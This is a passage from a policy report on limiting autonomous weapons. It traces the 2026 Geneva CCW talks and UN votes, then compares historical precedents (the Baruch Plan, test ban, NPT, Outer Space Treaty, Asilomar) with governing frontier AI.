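| Bombing from the air, 1899 and 1907 | Uncertain, then high | High | No | Yes, but mistakes look deliberate | Few | Failed |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | High | High | On paper | Yes | Few | Failed within weeks |
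| Use of gas, 1925 | Limited if the enemy can retaliate | Very high | Yes | Yes | Few | Mostly held in World War II |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Limited | Very high | Yes | Yes, with inspections | Many | Mostly held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Doubtful | Very high | Yes | No | Few at first | Large secret violation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | High | Yes | Partly | Few | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | High on a threatened border | High | Yes | Mostly | Many | Most members complied; five left |
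| Cluster munitions, 2008 | High | High | Yes, with exceptions | Mostly | Many | Members complied; one left |

Clear lines and low military value seem to help, as Scharre and Lamberth argue. But eight cases are too few to test five conditions, which have 32 possible combinations even if each is treated as simply met or unmet. The ratings also depend on hindsight, because it is easier to conclude that a weapon had little military value after armies have given it up.

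Famous treaties also cover an unrepresentative sample of weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states usually compete in military technology without any limits, and the table leaves out every weapon that nobody tried to restrict. If states tried to limit 10 of every 100 new weapons and half of those limits held, the success rate would be 50% among the attempts but 5% among all the weapons. For autonomous weapons, the rate among attempts is more relevant, because states are already trying to limit them. But that rate has to include the often forgotten attempts that never produced a treaty, such as Russia's proposal to ban submarines in 1899 and President Herbert Hoover's proposal to abolish tanks in 1932.

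Secrecy can also make the record look better than it is. In 1985, this table might have listed the biological weapons ban as a clear success.

### How autonomous weapons compare

Autonomous weapons differ so much in their targets that a single rating would be misleading.

| Condition | Weapons that target people | Weapons that target vehicles | Weapons that shoot down missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
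| Military value | High, though piloted drones can often do the job | High, especially under jamming | Very high, because people react too slowly |
| Perceived horror | High | Low | Very low |
| Clear line | Fairly clear | Unclear if it depends on place, time and nearby civilians | Clear |
| Ability to check | Poor before use, better afterward | Poor before use, better afterward | Fairly good for large systems |
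| States needed | Many | Many | Many |
| Closest precedent | Anti-personnel mines | Submarine rules | None, since few states want a limit |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has the best prospects. "No autonomous attacks on people" is almost as simple as "no gas", and the ICRC's proposed wording resembles the mine treaty's. Such a ban would still be much harder to achieve than the one on blinding lasers, because armies want these weapons more and dozens of states can build them. The most likely good outcome is similar to that of the mine treaty, with most states joining and complying, several major powers staying out, and some members leaving if they feel threatened.

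Limits on where and how long armies may use anti-vehicle weapons are less likely to hold in a major war. Like the rules on bombing and submarines, they allow a weapon in some circumstances but not others, and commanders under pressure tend to stretch such rules. The limits could still be useful in smaller wars, where an army has less to lose by obeying them. A ban on these weapons would be simpler, but few armies would accept it.

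For missile defenses, states mostly need rules for avoiding accidents. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states regulate behavior others can observe, such as how autonomous ships act near other ships, so governments wouldn't have to show each other any software. One side could still change its ships' behavior quickly with an update, but its rival would notice the next time their ships met.

States can ban a weapon more easily before their armies depend on it, but at that stage they don't know what they would be giving up. Germany rushed to develop poison gas in 1914 partly because it feared France would do so first, and neither side knew yet how little gas would change the war. Governments that expect autonomous weapons to be decisive may resist limits for the same reason, even if the weapons turn out to be less useful than they hope.

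### Whether the landmine campaign is a good model

Stop Killer Robots grew out of the same movement that won the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied earlier successes without adapting to a different problem.

Unlike a landmine, which people can photograph, count and dig up, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Rosert and Sauer therefore think states can't ban autonomous weapons as a category. They would instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in selecting and attacking a target.

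One of the most successful arguments for the mine ban was that a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that people who reject autonomous weapons for the same reason will have to accept them once the software can tell the difference. They would therefore lead with the argument from human dignity, which doesn't depend on how often the software makes mistakes. This is good advice for a ban on targeting people, but it is less useful for persuading armies to limit weapons that target vehicles, because few people think destroying an empty tank offends anyone's dignity.

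Campaigners have partly accepted this criticism in practice, since most no longer ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon. But they still defend the broader approach. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that draws on several global campaigns, recommends adapting their methods to harder times while keeping their basic principles.

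Campaigners against autonomous weapons could add that they followed the landmine model too loosely. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each gave up on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) after one failed attempt, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for ten years, partly because of the pandemic. Support for a mine ban grew from 14 states in 1995 to 122 signatories two years later. About 130 states already favor a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they do not include most of the states whose armies are likely to use the weapons first.

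Mines had also injured tens of thousands of civilians by the time governments met in Ottawa, and many survivors campaigned for the ban. Autonomous weapons have few confirmed victims so far, and campaigners are trying to win a ban before there are many more. They did this with blinding lasers, but armies are more eager to have autonomous weapons.

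## Whether the Geneva talks can still produce binding rules

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have stayed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade, although any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The review conference of November 2026 looked like their best chance yet to get a mandate to negotiate, because experts had finished a draft and most parties wanted to turn it into law.

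### Talks from 2014 to 2025

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. Among other things, the principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for using them, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. The principles are not binding and don't prohibit any particular weapon, which helps explain why the United States and Russia could both accept them. The group then made little progress. At the review conference of December 2021, Switzerland (2021) said on behalf of 16 states that the end of the group's latest session had "disappointed us deeply".

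That conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). In November 2023, the parties asked more specifically for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and the group's chair began drafting a text the next year. But a single party can hold up the work. Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the 2024 annual meeting unless the parties restricted observers, so the whole meeting was informal, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

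### Majorities in New York

No single state can block a vote in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, but the table shows only the committee votes.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | Opponents included |
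|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on states' views | Russia, India |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | Russia, North Korea |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations" | Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move to negotiations on "an instrument" | Russia, United States, Israel, North Korea, Belarus |

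Support for the resolutions has hardly changed while their requests have become more demanding. India voted against the first resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026, and the United States first voted against one in 2025. The resolutions can't oblige the CCW's parties to act, and the 2026 text called for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the 2026 vote in detail.

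The 163 votes therefore overstate support for a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that had said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. On October 22, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign's count had reached 98. In its headline, the campaign described all 98 as supporters of a binding instrument, but the legal news site Jurist reports that some were only open to negotiating one. The campaign's broadest count, 130, also includes states outside the CCW.

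These counts matter little in Geneva, where one party can block a proposal that the other 127 support, but they matter much more if supporters take the talks elsewhere. The October statement is probably the best guide to which governments would work for a treaty, because those that joined it backed a specific demand that the United States and Russia opposed.

### What the experts removed in September

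The expert group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post investigation. They worked in private, with the cameras off and no campaigners in the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent.

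The two delegations removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. They also removed a duty to consider ethics and a duty for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The review duty might have covered targeting support systems such as Maven as well as autonomous weapons. The final report also omits explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked something.

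Two other changes narrowed the report's scope. It no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, the stages when engineers decide what a weapon can recognize and whether anyone can stop it. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas the draft referred to international law in general. The narrower wording leaves out human rights law, which governs how police use force in peacetime.

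The report still includes a common description of autonomous weapons, restrictions on those that cannot comply with the law of war, and a requirement for human control and judgment. Its measures for reducing risk depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the report "a monumental result". Austria said it was "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Both comments are in the transcript of a United Nations meeting held a few days later, the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

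Treaty supporters accepted the cuts because otherwise they would have reached the November conference with no agreed report. They can propose the same clauses again, since the group recommended its text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". But the United States and Russia can now point to a version that every party has accepted and treat any additions as new demands. Supporters did gain both countries' written acceptance that humanitarian law requires human control and judgment, although the two would let each state decide how to provide it.

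### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States had three timetables to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on this subject, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States wanted five years of work on non-binding guidelines.

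Russia delayed the conference on the first day by objecting to its agenda. Early in the week, a clear majority still backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states wanted a faster one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed after that. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates for a treaty.

| Date and time | What states would do | What they would produce |
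|---|---|---|
| October 23 | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday, November 19, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
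| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

By 2:00 a.m., the supporters had given up any guarantee of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were removed. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, later confirmed, without naming them, that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026).

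The change of verb probably matters less than the night's other concessions. In 2019, Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. So elaborating an instrument can mean writing a treaty if states want one. The supporters lost more when "protocol" became "instrument", because a protocol to the CCW is a treaty, but an instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines. They also lost the only words about what the text should contain.

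Under the final decision, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, Jurist reports. The United States didn't get the five years it sought, or a commitment to a non-binding result. But it gave up little, because it can insist on a non-binding text when the group reaches that question.

### Progress or failure

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Thöni said the coming talks would have to settle which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. This is the two-tier approach, though the mandate no longer contained the words for it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, hailed a "significant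 achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The ICRC regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down", and one campaigner quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) called it a "nothing burger".

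Earlier mandates give some support to the Swiss view. The parties asked the group for "possible measures" in 2021, for "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now for the complete text of an instrument. At that rate, however, the word "protocol" might not appear until the next mandate, at the end of 2028, when armies may already depend on the weapons a protocol was meant to limit.

The critics are closer to the truth about binding rules. The United States and Russia can block the text in the expert group and again when the parties meet to adopt it. Nothing in the mandate makes either of them more likely to agree. The CCW's record isn't encouraging either, since its most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

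A weak mandate may be worse for treaty supporters than none. The group's old mandate was due to end in 2026, so a breakdown would have given supporters an obvious reason to leave. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". States accepted one anyway, which makes any later threat by treaty supporters to walk out less convincing.

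### Three ways forward

Supporters of binding rules can keep working in the CCW, ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, or write a treaty among themselves. The membership figures in the table are rough guesses based on the counts above.

| Route | Who could block it | Likely members | Effect if the main military powers oppose binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW sessions in 2027 and 2028 | Any party | Nearly all 128 parties, if the text is non-binding | No binding text, but perhaps shared guidelines |
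| General Assembly process | At most a third of the states voting, plus one | Perhaps 80 to 120 | A widely supported treaty that the main users ignore at first |
| Treaty among willing states | No outsider | Perhaps 40 to 80 at first | Stricter rules for members' own weapons and exports |

#### The 2027 and 2028 sessions

The CCW's great advantage is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part. Even a non-binding text could be useful if it led them to test their weapons more carefully or agree on how to avoid accidents. Scharre and Lamberth found that legal form has made little difference to whether states keep arms limits, which supports this route.

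A binding protocol is still possible. It would bind only the parties that separately accepted it, so the United States could allow its adoption without joining. Washington would have some reason to do so if the text closely followed the US Draft Articles, which mostly restate existing law. But such a protocol would permit a drone that searches for and attacks people in uniform, and supporters would have to decide whether a treaty that weak was worth having.

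Timing makes a stronger protocol unlikely. The next American president takes office in January 2029, after the mandate expires, so the government that opposed negotiations in 2026 will represent the United States throughout. Russia is even less likely to soften its position while it is fighting in Ukraine. In September, it told the other parties that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions".

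#### A General Assembly process

The Assembly could set up negotiations by majority vote and adopt the resulting treaty the same way. More than 60 UN members that never joined the CCW could take part. The treaty could also cover police and border guards, whereas the CCW deals with armed conflict.

If the Assembly required two-thirds of the votes cast, as it does on important questions, 51 of the 163 states on the winning side of the 163 to 5 vote in October 2026 could switch sides and the proposal would still pass, by 112 votes to 56. Some would probably switch or abstain, because voting to encourage the Geneva talks is much easier than voting to replace them. Britain, for example, told the other parties in September that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject. The Assembly has also been cautious so far. Its 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" outside the CCW, which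 disappointed Stop Killer Robots.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, shows how states can get around a veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained, though China joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty but never ratified it, and withdrew its signature in 2019.

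Treaty supporters could copy this method by using the next two years to write a complete protocol in Geneva, then taking it to the UN General Assembly if a state blocks it. But the states that blocked the arms trade text were fairly isolated, whereas this time the United States and Russia are both opposed. An Assembly vote could give a treaty legitimacy, but it couldn't make either of them join. Their diplomats would also expect this plan and could try to keep the Geneva text weak or unfinished.

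#### A treaty among willing states

A group of states could also start negotiations on its own, as Canada did on landmines. Løvold argues that governments serious about limiting these weapons will now have to act outside the CCW. They could restore everything the experts deleted in September, add the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people, and finish in about a year.

The seven states that proposed the 2027 timetable would be the natural core of any negotiations outside the CCW, but none is a leading military power. France, Germany and Italy would matter more because they have large arms industries, but they asked for negotiations inside the CCW and might not join any held elsewhere. The countries that left the landmine treaty because of Russia would be even harder to recruit.

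If the main military powers stayed out, the treaty would not protect anyone from their weapons, but it could still limit what members build, buy and export. If Germany or Italy joined, for instance, the treaty could stop their companies from selling cameras or guidance equipment for drones that hunt people. A member would also need to decide whether its troops may take part in an operation in which American forces use a banned weapon. The cluster munitions treaty lets members fight alongside states that haven't joined, and NATO countries would probably insist on a similar clause.

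If the most committed governments moved their diplomats and lawyers to new talks, they would have less influence over the text in Geneva, where the states most likely to use autonomous weapons will still be negotiating. They could limit that loss by attending both, but many small delegations already struggle to match the ten lawyers that the United States and Russia each sent in September.

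## Earlier agreements on dangerous technologies before their wide use

Diplomats in Geneva are trying to limit weapons that some armies already have. People who want conditions on advanced AI before it spreads would have to reach agreement sooner, while only a few developers have it. Governments and scientists have tried this before, most famously with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because failed nuclear plans show what to avoid.

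### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and an American committee worked out how to give them up. Under its plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still run power stations under license. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain too much if the system collapsed, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

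President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of June 14, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no country able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. One of the agency's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

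Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and only then consider how to enforce the ban.

The American and Soviet plans each required the rival to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made this criticism of his own government's plan. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted information about both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States while Soviet troops remained in Europe and Soviet physicists kept working on a bomb.

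On December 31, 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and decades later Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have refused to give it up. American officials never considered concessions on the main proposal either, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

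Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for so many reasons that better drafting would not have saved it. One reason was American overconfidence. People in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps would matter just as much in an agreement on frontier AI. If China had to open its data centers to inspectors while the United States kept its lead and its chip controls, Chinese officials would have good reason to compare the deal to the Baruch Plan. American officials could also be overconfident again. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was too sure that Soviet industry was far behind. Treasury Secretary Bessent is just as sure that China is many years behind in making chips, though he may be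 right.

Ownership is a major difference between atomic weapons in 1946 and frontier AI. In 1946, a government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, and nobody was selling them. An international agency that took over frontier AI would have to take it from private companies and their shareholders.

A nuclear bomb in storage rarely threatens the country that made it, so in 1946 Truman and Stalin mainly feared each other. If a government's developers lose control of an AI system, that government could suffer along with its rivals, which gives both sides a reason to cooperate that Truman and Stalin lacked. But by 1946 everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and no comparable event has convinced governments that losing control of AI is a real danger.

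### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers agreed on much less in 1963, after hundreds of nuclear tests and the Cuban missile crisis. They had suspended testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

A ban on all nuclear tests was hard to check because a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on distant instruments. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In August 1960, it proposed 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963, the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. By then, one set of talks had broken down after 353 meetings.

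In July 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested leaving underground tests out of a test ban, which would avoid the problem of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. Negotiators then reached agreement in only 12 days, a figure given in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water.

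The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not slow the arms race much. Most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests to date took place after 1963, mainly underground. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

Governments could make the same trade for AI, and would probably agree faster, by regulating only what outsiders can see, such as public releases and very large data centers. But nuclear testing moved underground, and AI developers could similarly keep their riskiest models internal and use them to help build successors. A rule that covers only public release could therefore miss the most important part of the problem.

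Fallout from nuclear tests helped bring about the test ban because it harmed the countries doing the testing. Researchers found radioactive strontium in American children's teeth, which alarmed voters. An AI accident could also harm the people who caused it. But fallout built up gradually and scientists could measure it, while a serious loss of control of an AI system might come with much less warning.

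Five years later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) addressed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. In May 1968, Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Johnson, asked graduating officers how long it would be until "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" built the bomb, according to *The Nuclear Club*. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them but had to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, the nuclear states agreed to help them develop civilian nuclear energy, as the Nuclear Museum explains.

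Italy complained about its "second-class status" under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Mexico pushed amendments that the United States tried to stop, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Even so, nearly every country has joined. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

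Before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was finished, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally come close to building a nuclear bomb, then withdraw and build one. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty with a fixed capability limit would have the same weakness, because a developer could lawfully gather the chips, data and staff needed to exceed that limit.

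Some writers want a similar bargain for AI. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", under which participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict chip sales to countries that stay out. The offer could appeal to countries that could not build frontier AI themselves.

But the leading powers would have to agree first, and they may not be ready to. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb. By then, each also had about as many weapons as it needed. A country that can still retaliate after an attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

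AI is also easier to copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that uranium is finite and a country has to mine and enrich it, while anyone who steals a trained model can copy it indefinitely. Inspectors who tracked every chip could still miss the theft of a frontier model, and the thief would need far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

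### Keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a clearer case of states acting early, because no country had yet stationed nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. Its members promise not to place such weapons in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space.

The bargaining was easy by Cold War standards. The United States said in 1962 that it had no plans to put such weapons in orbit, and in 1963 the UN General Assembly asked all countries not to do so. The superpowers agreed on a treaty in 1966 after a few months of formal talks. More than 110 countries have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. No country is known to have broken the ban.

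The superpowers gave up very little by agreeing not to put nuclear bombs in orbit. Missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. They had also seen that a nuclear explosion in space could hurt the country responsible. In July 1962, an American test about 400 kilometers above the Pacific damaged several satellites, including American ones.

They therefore accepted a rule that was hard to verify. Radar can detect a launch but not what a satellite carries, and the treaty doesn't provide for inspections in orbit.

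The Soviet Union also found a way around the wording by developing a missile that entered orbit but dropped its warhead before circling the Earth. American officials decided that this didn't violate the treaty, because the weapon never completed an orbit and the Soviet tests carried no nuclear warhead. The ban came under new strain in 2024, when the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the rule.

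When the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, only two countries could realistically have put them there, and neither had a company that expected to make money from doing so. This precedent suggests that an AI agreement is more feasible when it covers things nobody wants to do yet, such as giving a model control over nuclear launches. Agreement to limit general capability is much less likely, because every developer wants more of it.

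### Gene splicing at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could spread in bacteria. The scientists had no power to enforce this, but researchers seem to have complied.

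About 140 people, mostly biologists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference center in California. Some prominent scientists, including James Watson, opposed any rules. Lawyers warned the participants that they could be liable for accidents. Most participants agreed that research could resume if the precautions matched the risk, but that a few experiments should wait for better safeguards.

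The most original idea from the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA was to use bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments had to wait until the microbiologist Roy Curtiss made a suitable strain, which U.S. officials certified in 1976. OpenAI's proposal would similarly have developers stop at a capability limit until safeguards are adequate. But other scientists could test whether a strain survived outside the laboratory, whereas developers don't yet agree on how to tell if an AI system is under control.

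In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. The NIH relaxed the rules over the next few years as experiments proved safer than people had feared, and no serious accident is known to have resulted from this research.

Asilomar is in some ways the closest match for frontier AI. The researchers who built the technology saw the danger first, and an accident would probably have hurt laboratory staff before anyone else. These researchers also paused early, when relatively few laboratories had the skills to use it.

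The biggest difference between recombinant DNA research and AI is money. Most of the DNA researchers worked at universities on public grants, so a few months' delay risked little except the chance to publish first, and the NIH could punish violations by withdrawing funding. The NIH rules didn't bind private firms, though many followed them voluntarily, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened only in 1976. AI developers pay for their own research and compete for huge revenues, so they would find the same kind of promise much harder to keep.

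The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but the secret Soviet weapons program later used gene splicing to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Scientists can more easily prevent careless research by their colleagues than stop a government's weapons program.

AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017, at a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, and adopted 23 principles. One said that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said the principle bothered him because it had no "operational form". Each side in a race can blame the other. By contrast, the biologists who met there in 1975 had specified which experiments to stop and which precautions to take.

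### How frontier AI compares

| Technology and date | Who owned it | Who had it | Could outsiders see it? | Would an accident harm its maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | One government | One country | Poorly | Rarely |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Governments | Four countries | Yes, except some underground tests | Yes, through fallout |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Nobody yet | Two countries could have built them | Launches, but not what they carried | Possibly |
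| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Governments | Five countries | Large plants, with inspections | Rarely |
| Gene splicing, 1975 | Mostly universities | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Through publications | Yes, staff first |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Companies | A few developers, mostly in two countries | Large data centers, but not their use | Yes, if they lose control of it |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Armed forces and manufacturers | Dozens of countries | Hardly, before use | Sometimes, but mostly others |

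Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style rules may suit AI that is dangerous, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Rules like those for genetic engineering might fit better if AI is dangerous but easily accessible. Frontier AI now looks more like the first kind because training it takes so many chips. It will become more like the second if developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, so rules that rely on monitoring chips may not work for long.

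*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while "weaponized AI promises to be neither". That describes a small autonomous drone well, but it describes a frontier training run much less well, because the run needs a data center that satellites can see. The same paper finds no political will to create an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention one.

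### Autonomous weapons as an early test

The Future of Life Institute has argued that autonomous weapons are a dry run for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An essay written for the institute, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), lists the similarities:

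- rivals are naturally drawn into a dangerous race;
- armed forces are certain to be involved with the weapons and may be involved with AGI;
- the same is true of national governments, which are likely to be involved with AGI;
- developers have reasons for secrecy;
- it is unclear who is morally responsible for what the system does;
- people may be unable to predict or control it;
- early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

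The essay argues that the institutions needed to govern AGI won't appear without earlier groundwork. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, avoid military questions to make agreement easier, so they would have no practice with the hardest part of the problem. Talks on autonomous weapons would give rival powers that practice. The essay also calls these weapons the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate, since few people liked them and no strong industry lobbied for them.

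If that was true, the Geneva result is a very bad sign, because governments that can't agree on an easy case are unlikely to agree on a hard one. But agreement on autonomous weapons has become harder since 2020. Armies have seen in Ukraine what drones can do under jamming, manufacturers now have large orders, and the Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Agreement might have been easier in 2020, though states didn't reach one then either.

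The similarity is also weaker than the list suggests. In reply to the essay, one critic argued that the first powerful AGI could well come from companies working on science or profitable services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. The essay's author conceded that autonomous weapons would then be a less relevant precedent. Companies do build the most capable models today, but governments have become deeply involved, for example through export controls on Anthropic's models, so the precedent still has some value.

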